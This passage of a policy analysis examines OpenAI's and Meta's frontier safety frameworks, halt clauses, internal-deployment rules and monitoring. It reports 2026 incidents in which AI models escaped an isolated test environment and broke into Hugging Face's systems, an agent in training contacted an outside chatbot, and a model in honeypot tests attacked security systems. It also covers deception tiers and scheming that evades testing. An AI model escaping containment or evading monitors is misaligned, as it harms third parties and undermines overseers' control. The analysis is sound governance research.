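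This improved on the beta, in which deployment meant release. But OpenAI doesn't say what makes an agent significant or an increase substantial, and leaves unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group. A series of internal agents, each slightly better than the last, might all fall outside the rule.

Version 2 has a section headed "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development". The text under that heading requires extra safeguards for Critical models "during development", whether or not they are released, but doesn't mention internal use. The heading suggests that OpenAI meant the safeguards to be ready before staff used a Critical model, though the company never wrote that down as a requirement.

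The only specific safeguards for internal use are the ones in the cybersecurity row. For large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must show that a misaligned model could not escape human control and cause severe harm. It can do this by establishing one or more of five claims:

- the model can't carry out the harmful task on its own;
- it acts on human values reliably, even in unfamiliar situations;
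- it follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule out the harm;
- people and AI monitors would catch harmful actions and stop them;
- the model lacks the access it would need, for example because it has no internet connection.

Some of these claims are difficult to make about a research agent. It is meant to work alone, so the first claim is hard to sustain, and it needs access to code and computers, which weakens the last. OpenAI would probably have to argue that the model was aligned or that the monitors were good enough. The evidence it would accept for alignment includes testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the record of earlier models. AI Lab Watch objected that such tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that testers never saw it. Mowshowitz accepted monitoring and restrictions as one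 layer of defence but thought it madness to make them the main plan.

### If a rival is less careful

Version 2 introduced a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a competitor is less careful. To use it, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the competitor has a High or Critical system in the same category without comparable protection, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support the claim that they are.

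Under both the old and new versions of its framework, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if the safeguards were good enough. The old version's "medium risk" limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. The new version lets OpenAI use weaker safeguards if a rival has released a similar model. Fortune (2025) somewhat overstated this change when it reported that OpenAI, which had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk", might now release a "critical risk" model if a rival had done so.

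Experts disagreed about the update as a whole, but the two detailed reviews were fairly favorable about this part. AI Lab Watch doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but thought a public promise was better than none and that the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the duty to announce created a good incentive, since OpenAI would be drawing attention to another company's recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's safeguards included everything the rival's did and more, because otherwise two companies could each lower their standards while blaming the other. He also worried that OpenAI might use a competitor that was well behind as an excuse.

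The clause applies when a rival might "develop or release" such a system. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, mentions only release. The difference matters for AI research, where a rival may never release its best system. Under the framework's wording, an unreleased research model at another company would be enough to trigger the clause, although OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously what safeguards a competitor used in private.

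The reasoning behind the clause also suits biological weapons better than automated research. Once a careless company has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, anyone can use it, so a second such model adds less danger. But if a rival loses control of its research agents, OpenAI's own agents are no safer, and two companies racing ahead with weak oversight are probably more dangerous than one. OpenAI, which makes the assessment itself, should therefore find it hard to show that lowering its safeguards for self-improvement would leave the overall risk unchanged.

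### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

OpenAI kept version 2 of the Preparedness Framework when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and described the older document as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers smaller harms (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident) than version 2, which concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

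Its coverage of internal use is narrow. OpenAI applies its risk processes to models that outsiders can use. It extends them to internal models only "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, and only for the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. OpenAI's description of that risk closely follows the wording of SB 53. Internal use also carries risks that don't involve circumventing oversight. For example, a model could double the speed of AI research while doing exactly what its developers asked.

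In this document, OpenAI treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control, not as a separate category. It sets three tiers for loss of control.

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to deceive | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as human experts | Deceives only in narrow cases, with heavy prompting | Does well-defined coding tasks; may underperform slightly on a test if told to |
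| 2 | Roughly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Completes whole software projects; hides flaws that survive expert review |
| 3 | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control | Gains resources and expands its capacity despite active countermeasures |

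Each tier combines skill at work with skill at deception, though a model might have only one of them. OpenAI doesn't explain where it would place a model that excelled at engineering but showed no ability to deceive. The tiers don't measure the speed of research, so they have no equivalent of the fivefold test. OpenAI also doesn't attach a particular response to any tier, so a model could reach the third tier without triggering a halt.

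OpenAI instead bases its decisions on residual risk. If that risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model "for continued development and internal use (where applicable)" as well as for deployment. This suggests that development and internal use also need approval, but the prohibition covers only deployment. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is stricter because it also makes development and use conditional on acceptable risk. The Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of the document that the Code requires, so the full version may contain firmer rules.

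Some provisions affect internal use. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. For models under the EU's rules, it will update its report if connecting a model to OpenAI's own systems materially increases the risk.

The division between the two documents could have legal consequences. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document California can hold it to under SB 53, but the halt clause is in version 2 of the other framework. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI says the two together describe its practices, and that the newer one refers readers to version 2 for details of who makes decisions. Still, the promise to stop development would be easier to enforce if OpenAI had repeated it in the document it wrote for regulators.

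### New stages in autumn 2026

OpenAI began to describe stricter practices after a summer in which its agents broke into another company's systems and it paused some training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that it should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. This requirement would apply whether or not a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI called the guidelines initial and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

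On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separated research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. The details appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research covers training, testing and using a model in an isolated environment without internet access. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for ordinary work outside that environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before a model leaves isolation, staff test whether it tries to get round safety restrictions and how easily they can monitor it. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce at both stages.

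These rules deal with internal use far more directly than version 2 did. Under their definition of it, even a large team of agents working in isolation can count as research. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Such agents don't go through the tests for leaving isolation, but they remain under monitoring, and OpenAI can cut off their output within 35 seconds.

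### Would OpenAI have to switch off the research model?

Under version 2, the model in the test case would probably be High in self-improvement, since thousands of copies that can each do most of a research engineer's work amount to at least one capable assistant for every researcher. It would probably not be Critical, because a good engineer is less capable than a superhuman scientist and it would take months to confirm the fivefold speed-up. The self-improvement list would require tighter security, but the copies could keep running.

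The cybersecurity category might cover a model that the self-improvement category does not. A model that can write and debug software at this level may well rate High in cybersecurity, and running thousands of copies is surely a large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI would then need safeguards against misalignment. This is an odd way to protect AI research, because whether the safeguards are required depends on the model's skill at hacking.

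If the model did reach Critical, OpenAI would have to "halt further development", and it never defines development in version 2. The phrase could mean three different things in practice:

- **No more training of this model.** Training is already over, so the clause would change nothing.
- **No training of its successors either.** The copies could go on designing experiments and writing code, but OpenAI could not use the results to train a better model.
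- **No work that advances AI capabilities.** The copies would have to stop their research, though perhaps not their work on safety.

The wording favours the narrowest reading, since version 2 refers to safeguards during "the development of the covered system" and the beta referred to "that model". But the clause's purpose supports a broader reading. OpenAI says it worries that Critical self-improvement could speed up AI research until the company's oversight can't keep pace. That danger comes from using the finished model, so a ban on further training wouldn't address it. The beta also gives some support for a broader reading, because OpenAI promised there to continue "capabilities-enhancing development" only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe, and it didn't limit that promise to one model.

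Even the broadest reading would stop the copies only until OpenAI had specified its Critical standard. The chief executive or a delegate would decide which reading to follow, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists "building an automated AI researcher" as part of the first of the company's three main goals. Whoever made the decision would therefore be choosing whether to stop using something OpenAI had set out to build.

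## How OpenAI applied its thresholds in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and first rated one Critical in that category in September. The February rating started an argument about when a model needs safeguards for use inside the company. In the weeks before the September rating, OpenAI stopped part of its training. Although neither rating was for AI research, they are the best guide to how OpenAI would handle a model that automates research, because version 2 of its Preparedness Framework has almost the same halt clause for cybersecurity and AI research.

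### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

The February model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. Version 2 lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, warned that OpenAI might have skipped them. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disagreed, arguing that the extra protections apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

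This reading makes some sense, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long attack by itself. But under it, whether the safeguards applied depended on a capability for which OpenAI had published no threshold. Outsiders couldn't check what OpenAI said about GPT-5.3-Codex or tell how autonomous a later model would have to be before OpenAI changed its answer.

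OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a more autonomous model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

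This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI stopping its own staff from using a model. OpenAI did so because of how the model behaved. Earlier tests had missed the problem, and OpenAI noticed it only because people were already using the model. This supports careful, limited internal use, but it is also a reason to doubt any framework that relies on tests alone to decide when internal use may begin.

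### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure the full risk, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that was similar in scale to the public GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI did not plan to release. Conditions on release would therefore never have applied to it.

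Several experts told Nolan that the break-in seemed to put OpenAI past its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a match for that definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the model didn't match, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

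Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he pointed out a way for OpenAI to disagree. Version 2 requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. Johnson had a stronger argument when he returned to the February complaint. OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex from the internal safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in the break-in had reportedly worked independently for days. OpenAI might have replied that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment. It didn't answer Nolan's specific questions, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

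OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High before the break-in became public, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that the research model had fallen short of Critical, but OpenAI didn't explain why in its three main posts about Astra. The lack of explanation matters for internal use because the company's most serious incident involved a model that only its staff could run, and the public never saw a reasoned rating for it.

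Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped during testing because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

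### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's next warning concerned Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring for risky actions to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing.

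Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of research tasks into more secure environments, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

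OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. It expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

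In the same post, OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It named two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and noted that the second exists during internal development as well as after release. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

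### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

| What stopped | Main stated reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures during internal use | By 20 July, with limits |
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with possible internet access, from July | The break-in | Task by task, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in, with the evidence about Astra as a further reason | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
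| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Task by task; many tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Training and testing of the most capable models, from 20 September | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 1 October |

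Only the measures of 7 August followed directly from a threshold. The evidence about Astra contributed to some of the others, but OpenAI was mostly reacting to things its models had done.

The September stoppage was arguably the most complete, and it was unrelated to any new capability rating. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information had gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated, and added two independent barriers.

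If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI fell far short of the target it had set in August. The monitors worked quickly, but there was a delay between a person looking at the alert and the work stopping. OpenAI has since built Control Room, the central system behind its 35-second cut-off. Control Room removes nearly all the delay in carrying out an order to stop, but not the time staff spend deciding whether to give one.

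### Why the largest run resumed

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after it disclosed the hold and four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The run was meant to train future versions of Astra. OpenAI said only that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

On 18 August OpenAI had said that it first wanted to use smaller training runs and tests to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It had also described the kinds of control it would require, such as stronger isolation of any task that runs code written by a model. But it didn't say how much evidence would be enough, or which results had persuaded it to go ahead.

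The best public evidence comes from two tests that OpenAI reported on 1 September. For one, the company added "honeypots" to the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the break-in. These were tempting targets that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, pursued them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. The other test began just after an automatic reviewer had refused to let the model take an action, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

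The fall from 56% to zero is weaker evidence for restarting the run than it looks. Both tests measured whether Astra respected security restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope, which OpenAI had given particular attention in training. OpenAI based one of the tests on an incident it already understood. A model could pass both and still misbehave in a situation nobody had thought to simulate. The tests also measured Astra before the restart, and the restarted run would change the model through further trial and error.

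The incident with the outside chatbot happened about three weeks after the restart. It did little harm compared with July, and monitoring caught it. But the summer's work had been meant partly to keep models in training off the internet, and there was a gap in that protection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes further work in which the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. OpenAI kept strengthening its containment for nearly two months after it had judged the largest run safe enough to restart.

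### Whether this was the halt that version 2 promised

OpenAI acted earlier than it had promised to. The halt clause applies once a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August the company only suspected that Astra had. It could have carried on until it had proof. Instead, it behaved as though the 2023 beta, under which a forecast was enough to stop training, still applied.

Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements and continued, as did smaller training runs. OpenAI still let its staff use Astra under certain conditions, mainly monitoring and tighter security, and paused whatever failed to meet them.

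Compliance is also hard to judge because the clause only requires OpenAI to have "specified" its safeguards. On 7 August the company published its list of stricter controls in the same post as its warning about Astra, so it could have argued that it had met the condition immediately. But it held the largest run until it had new requirements in place, which was closer to the beta's promise of safeguards in place than to the text in force.

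The timing also doesn't fit a halt triggered by the Critical threshold. Axios reported that OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference described "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Forlini dates that presentation to 5 August, a day before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. On 18 August OpenAI attributed the slowdown jointly to the break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. By 1 September it was describing the two-week pause as a response to the break-in.

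The slowdown was partial, and OpenAI decided on much of it outside the framework. The company more or less agreed, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and writing that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outstripped safety. He also said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

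Outside observers disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She takes pacing to mean that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a sceptical reader pointed out that OpenAI had paused only some of its training, and for two weeks.

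The sceptics are right about the scope, but a company that wanted an easy gesture would probably have chosen a different one. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, so OpenAI was slowing down while its main rival was not. OpenAI never used the clause in version 2 that lets it relax safeguards when a competitor is less careful. But it chose for itself what to stop and when to start again, and a less cautious management could have stopped much less and still claimed to follow the same text.

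### AI self-improvement in the Astra decisions

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical in any category, so OpenAI had put no model at Critical in AI self-improvement before September 2026. On 7 August, though, OpenAI said that models were approaching levels of self-improvement, biological, chemical and cybersecurity capability that had been far off when it wrote its first framework.

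OpenAI's September post arguing that Astra was safe to release dealt with hacking and misaligned behaviour, but included no self-improvement rating, test or score. OpenAI left the fuller account of its safety, security and alignment testing to the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a launch. The company gave rapid internal progress as one of its reasons for the slowdown, but didn't say how much of that progress came from AI models. An outsider would need to know that to judge how close OpenAI was to its self-improvement thresholds.

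The Astra case also shows that a hacking threshold is much easier to apply than a research threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating, because experts could give the model a well-defended system and see whether it broke in. No comparable demonstration exists for a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the fivefold speed test takes months to confirm. If OpenAI waited for that confirmation, the model would be in heavy internal use the whole time. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to act before the rating was confirmed, as it did with Astra, but version 2 doesn't require that.

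In August, the Financial Times and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of who would make that judgement. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe different people leading on different risks, so they conflict less than it seems.

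It is reassuring that someone is therefore responsible for self-improvement in particular, but a research model's risks can fall into more than one category. Version 2 ties safeguards against misalignment to the cybersecurity rating, so the self-improvement lead could judge a model correctly and still have to rely on a colleague's rating to get it monitored. Several senior safety staff had also left recently, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios.

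### New rules for continuing to train

OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines on 28 September, while its most capable models were on hold for the second time. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

This would close a gap that Astra had exposed. Under the halt clause, development continues until someone decides that a model is Critical. Under the new guidelines, the company would have to argue that a run is safe before continuing it, whatever the model's rating.

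OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models show new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability. It wrote that documentation "should be required", but did not say that it already was. The guidelines apply to training, so a developer could stop a run because its documentation was inadequate and still use the last finished version of the model for research.

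### New rules for internal deployment

OpenAI's three-stage rules of 18 November fill much of that gap. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 gives the details.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, in its view, alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for everyday work, isolation largely ends and the model gains access to the company's code and messages. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring, automatic safeguards and alignment, even though alignment is the protection it trusts least. The tests before a model leaves isolation are therefore especially important. Besides looking for particular failures, staff replay records of past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave.

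OpenAI's employees get the same filters as the public to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This partly addresses Stix and colleagues' concern about internal versions with weaker safeguards. OpenAI also generally asks staff who use Codex to turn on a reviewer that checks risky actions and sends them back to the user. During internal use, monitoring looks especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to the wrong place. When OpenAI releases the model, staff review the alerts from its internal use and look for changes in its behaviour.

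The new rules are a large improvement on version 2. In February, OpenAI could argue that a model with High hacking skills didn't need safeguards for internal use because it wasn't autonomous enough. The new rules make testing and monitoring a normal part of internal deployment, so a frontier model would have some protection even if OpenAI made the same argument.

The oversight is less firm. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage but doesn't have to. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, but neither step would take a model away from staff who were already using it. OpenAI did take the long-running model away from staff, but it has not said which findings would lead it to do so again.

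The tests also measure how a model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it, not how much it speeds up research. The model in the test case could respect every restriction, hide nothing from its monitors and pass the review. Its thousands of copies could then work on the company's real code to build a successor. OpenAI would be well placed to notice if one of them tried to sabotage the work, but nothing in these rules would make the company slow down if research were moving too fast.

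### The promised rewrite, and California's lawsuit

On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In the autumn the company published guidelines on safety cases, work on containment, Control Room and the rules for each stage, but no new framework. None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November is a new version. The document of 18 November described current practice and left the thresholds and the halt clause in version 2. OpenAI had once expected to finish the revision before it had a Critical model, but it released its first such model before publishing the revision.

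The delay matters because the autumn rules are in posts on OpenAI's website, outside the Frontier Governance Framework that it named for SB 53, which makes them easier to drop. If OpenAI stopped monitoring internal use next year, a prosecutor would first have to show that the relevant post formed part of the company's legal framework. Moving the autumn rules into the Frontier Governance Framework would settle that question and expose OpenAI to penalties for breaking them.

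California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026 under unfair-competition and nuisance law, so the state doesn't have to prove that the research model was Critical or that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. According to the complaint's caption, the state is seeking an injunction and abatement, which is an order to remove the cause of a nuisance. If the state won, a court could in principle tell OpenAI how to isolate or monitor the models it runs internally, and OpenAI could not change that order by publishing a new version of its framework.

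## Meta: from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing any model that reached its highest threshold and could not be made safe. Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" (safeguards). The new framework still covers internal use much better than the old one. Meta added a test for models that can do AI research, counted internal use as a form of deployment, and committed to reporting the risks of internal use to the authorities. But it did not make clear which of its deployment rules apply inside the company, or how it would choose between High and Critical for a model that can do AI research.

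### What "stop" meant in 2025

Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Staff started with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. They then described a "threat scenario", a course of events that might be enough to cause that outcome, and tested how much a model would help.

A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. It was High if it gave significant help without making the scenario possible. Meta labeled its responses "Stop development" at Critical, "Do not release" at High and "Release" at Moderate.

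The stop could end in two ways. Meta would pause development while it looked for safeguards and for any other barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found a barrier, it would add it to the framework as a new scenario and rate the model again, which could lower the rating to High. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had "identified" adequate mitigations. This requirement is no stricter than OpenAI's, which asks for "specified" safeguards.

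Meta's framework mentioned AI research only in passing. When preparing a model for testing, Meta would consider "automated AI R&D" because it might help someone improve the model's other capabilities. A model that could replace Meta's own researchers would not have reached any threshold unless it also helped with weapons, hacking or fraud.

Meta's framework restricted access to Critical-risk models to "a small number of experts", and access to High-risk models to a core research team. Neither rule mentioned internal use, but in a company with thousands of engineers, either would have sharply reduced it.

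### What changed in April 2026

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What makes a model High | It gives significant help towards a threat scenario but does not enable it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response at High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
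| Access at High | A core research team | Heightened controls on access to the weights |
| What makes a model Critical | It would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Response at Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
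| Access at Critical | A small number of experts | Heightened controls on access to the weights, as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |

"Uniquely enable" was a very demanding standard because it meant that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If two companies had equally capable models, neither would be unique, and on a strict reading Meta would never have had to stop. To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be a material factor, so it can meet this standard even if a rival's model is equally dangerous. One of the two routes to Critical still requires "uniquely enable", but a model can now be rated Critical through the other.

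Meta also tightened the rule for deciding which catastrophes to cover. Under both versions, an outcome counts only if people could not bring it about with existing tools. The 2026 version doesn't count general-purpose AI among those tools, so the spread of capable models can't by itself remove an outcome from the list. This helps with the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

So Meta's thresholds became easier to reach just as its responses became milder, though parts of the document differ on how much milder. In its table of thresholds, Meta says it will continue developing a Critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define. In the stricter explanation that follows, Meta says it will continue only once it has finished its risk assessments and has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate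 or lower. It also says the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need access to the model to work on it.

Read literally, that explanation is a halt clause, and a better one than the 2025 version, which Meta could have satisfied by identifying safeguards on paper. The change of label still matters, because managers who wanted to continue under "Stop development" had to justify lifting a stop. "Develop with Mitigations" makes continuing the default, so someone has to argue that the conditions for it have not been met.

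The bigger loss for internal use is in the rows on access. Meta no longer says that only a few experts, or one core team, may work with a dangerous model. Instead, it promises controls on access to the weights, which guard against theft and tampering. Those controls don't stop an engineer from running thousands of copies through an internal service, because that can be done without touching the weights.

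The words "commercially practicable" were already in the 2025 version. In both versions, they qualify the security requirements for Critical models but not for High ones, so Meta allows itself to weigh the cost of protection only for the models whose theft would do the most harm.

### Meta's reasons

In its 8 April announcement, Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", citing a wider range of risks, stronger decisions about deployment and a new series of public safety reports. Those are real improvements. Before April, Meta was one of six developers in METR's tabulation whose frameworks did not cover automated AI research.

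The announcement does not explain why Meta removed "Stop". Meta promises in the framework to record a justification for each modification in its change log, but the April entry lists the changes without giving reasons. The closest thing to a reason is a general passage, carried over from 2025, about weighing the benefits of AI against its risks.

One reasonable defence of the change is that the old promise was unlikely ever to take effect, because it applied only if a model was the sole possible means to a catastrophe, whereas Meta rated its first model under the new framework High almost at once. But Meta could have lowered the trigger and kept the commitment to stop development. As a signatory of the Seoul commitments, it had promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below its thresholds. Meta cited those commitments when it set out the scope of the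 2025 framework, but dropped the reference from the same passage in 2026. The new text is compatible with the Seoul promise, but readers have to infer what Meta would do if it found no adequate safeguards.

### The test for autonomous AI research

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that matters in the real world, and have no practical way of recovering that power. It protects two of its own abilities that would have to fail before a disaster could follow: evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation. It doesn't try to list the possible disasters.

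Meta's framework covers AI research in its part on evaluation. The threat scenario is that AI development accelerates until new capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the organisation can test for them. Under this framework, Meta could therefore accept any pace of research as long as its testers kept up.

The assessment has three steps:

1. **Capability checkpoint.** Can the model autonomously and consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more? If it fails this and the other checkpoints for loss of control, Meta rates it moderate or lower and requires no specific safeguards.
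2. **Enhanced evaluation.** Can the model autonomously do research tasks representative of the work of "a senior research engineer improving AI capabilities at Meta"? Alternatively, is AI progress accelerating substantially compared with historical rates?
3. **Rating.** If the model could substantially contribute to the scenario, Meta carries out more threat modelling and prepares safety cases to decide whether it is High or Critical.

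The best models passed Meta's two-hour checkpoint before Meta published it. METR reported in November 2026 that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If growth between those dates was steady, the best models reached two hours in the summer of 2025 and eight or nine hours by April 2026. The comparison is rough, because METR has since moved to harder tasks and because "consistently" means more than half the time. But 27 hours is more than thirteen times the checkpoint, which is a large enough gap to allow for both differences.

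A low checkpoint makes sense for a screening test, which should catch every model that might be dangerous, and Meta describes its first-stage evaluations as sensitive detectors. But once every frontier model crosses the checkpoint, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the result depends on the enhanced evaluation.

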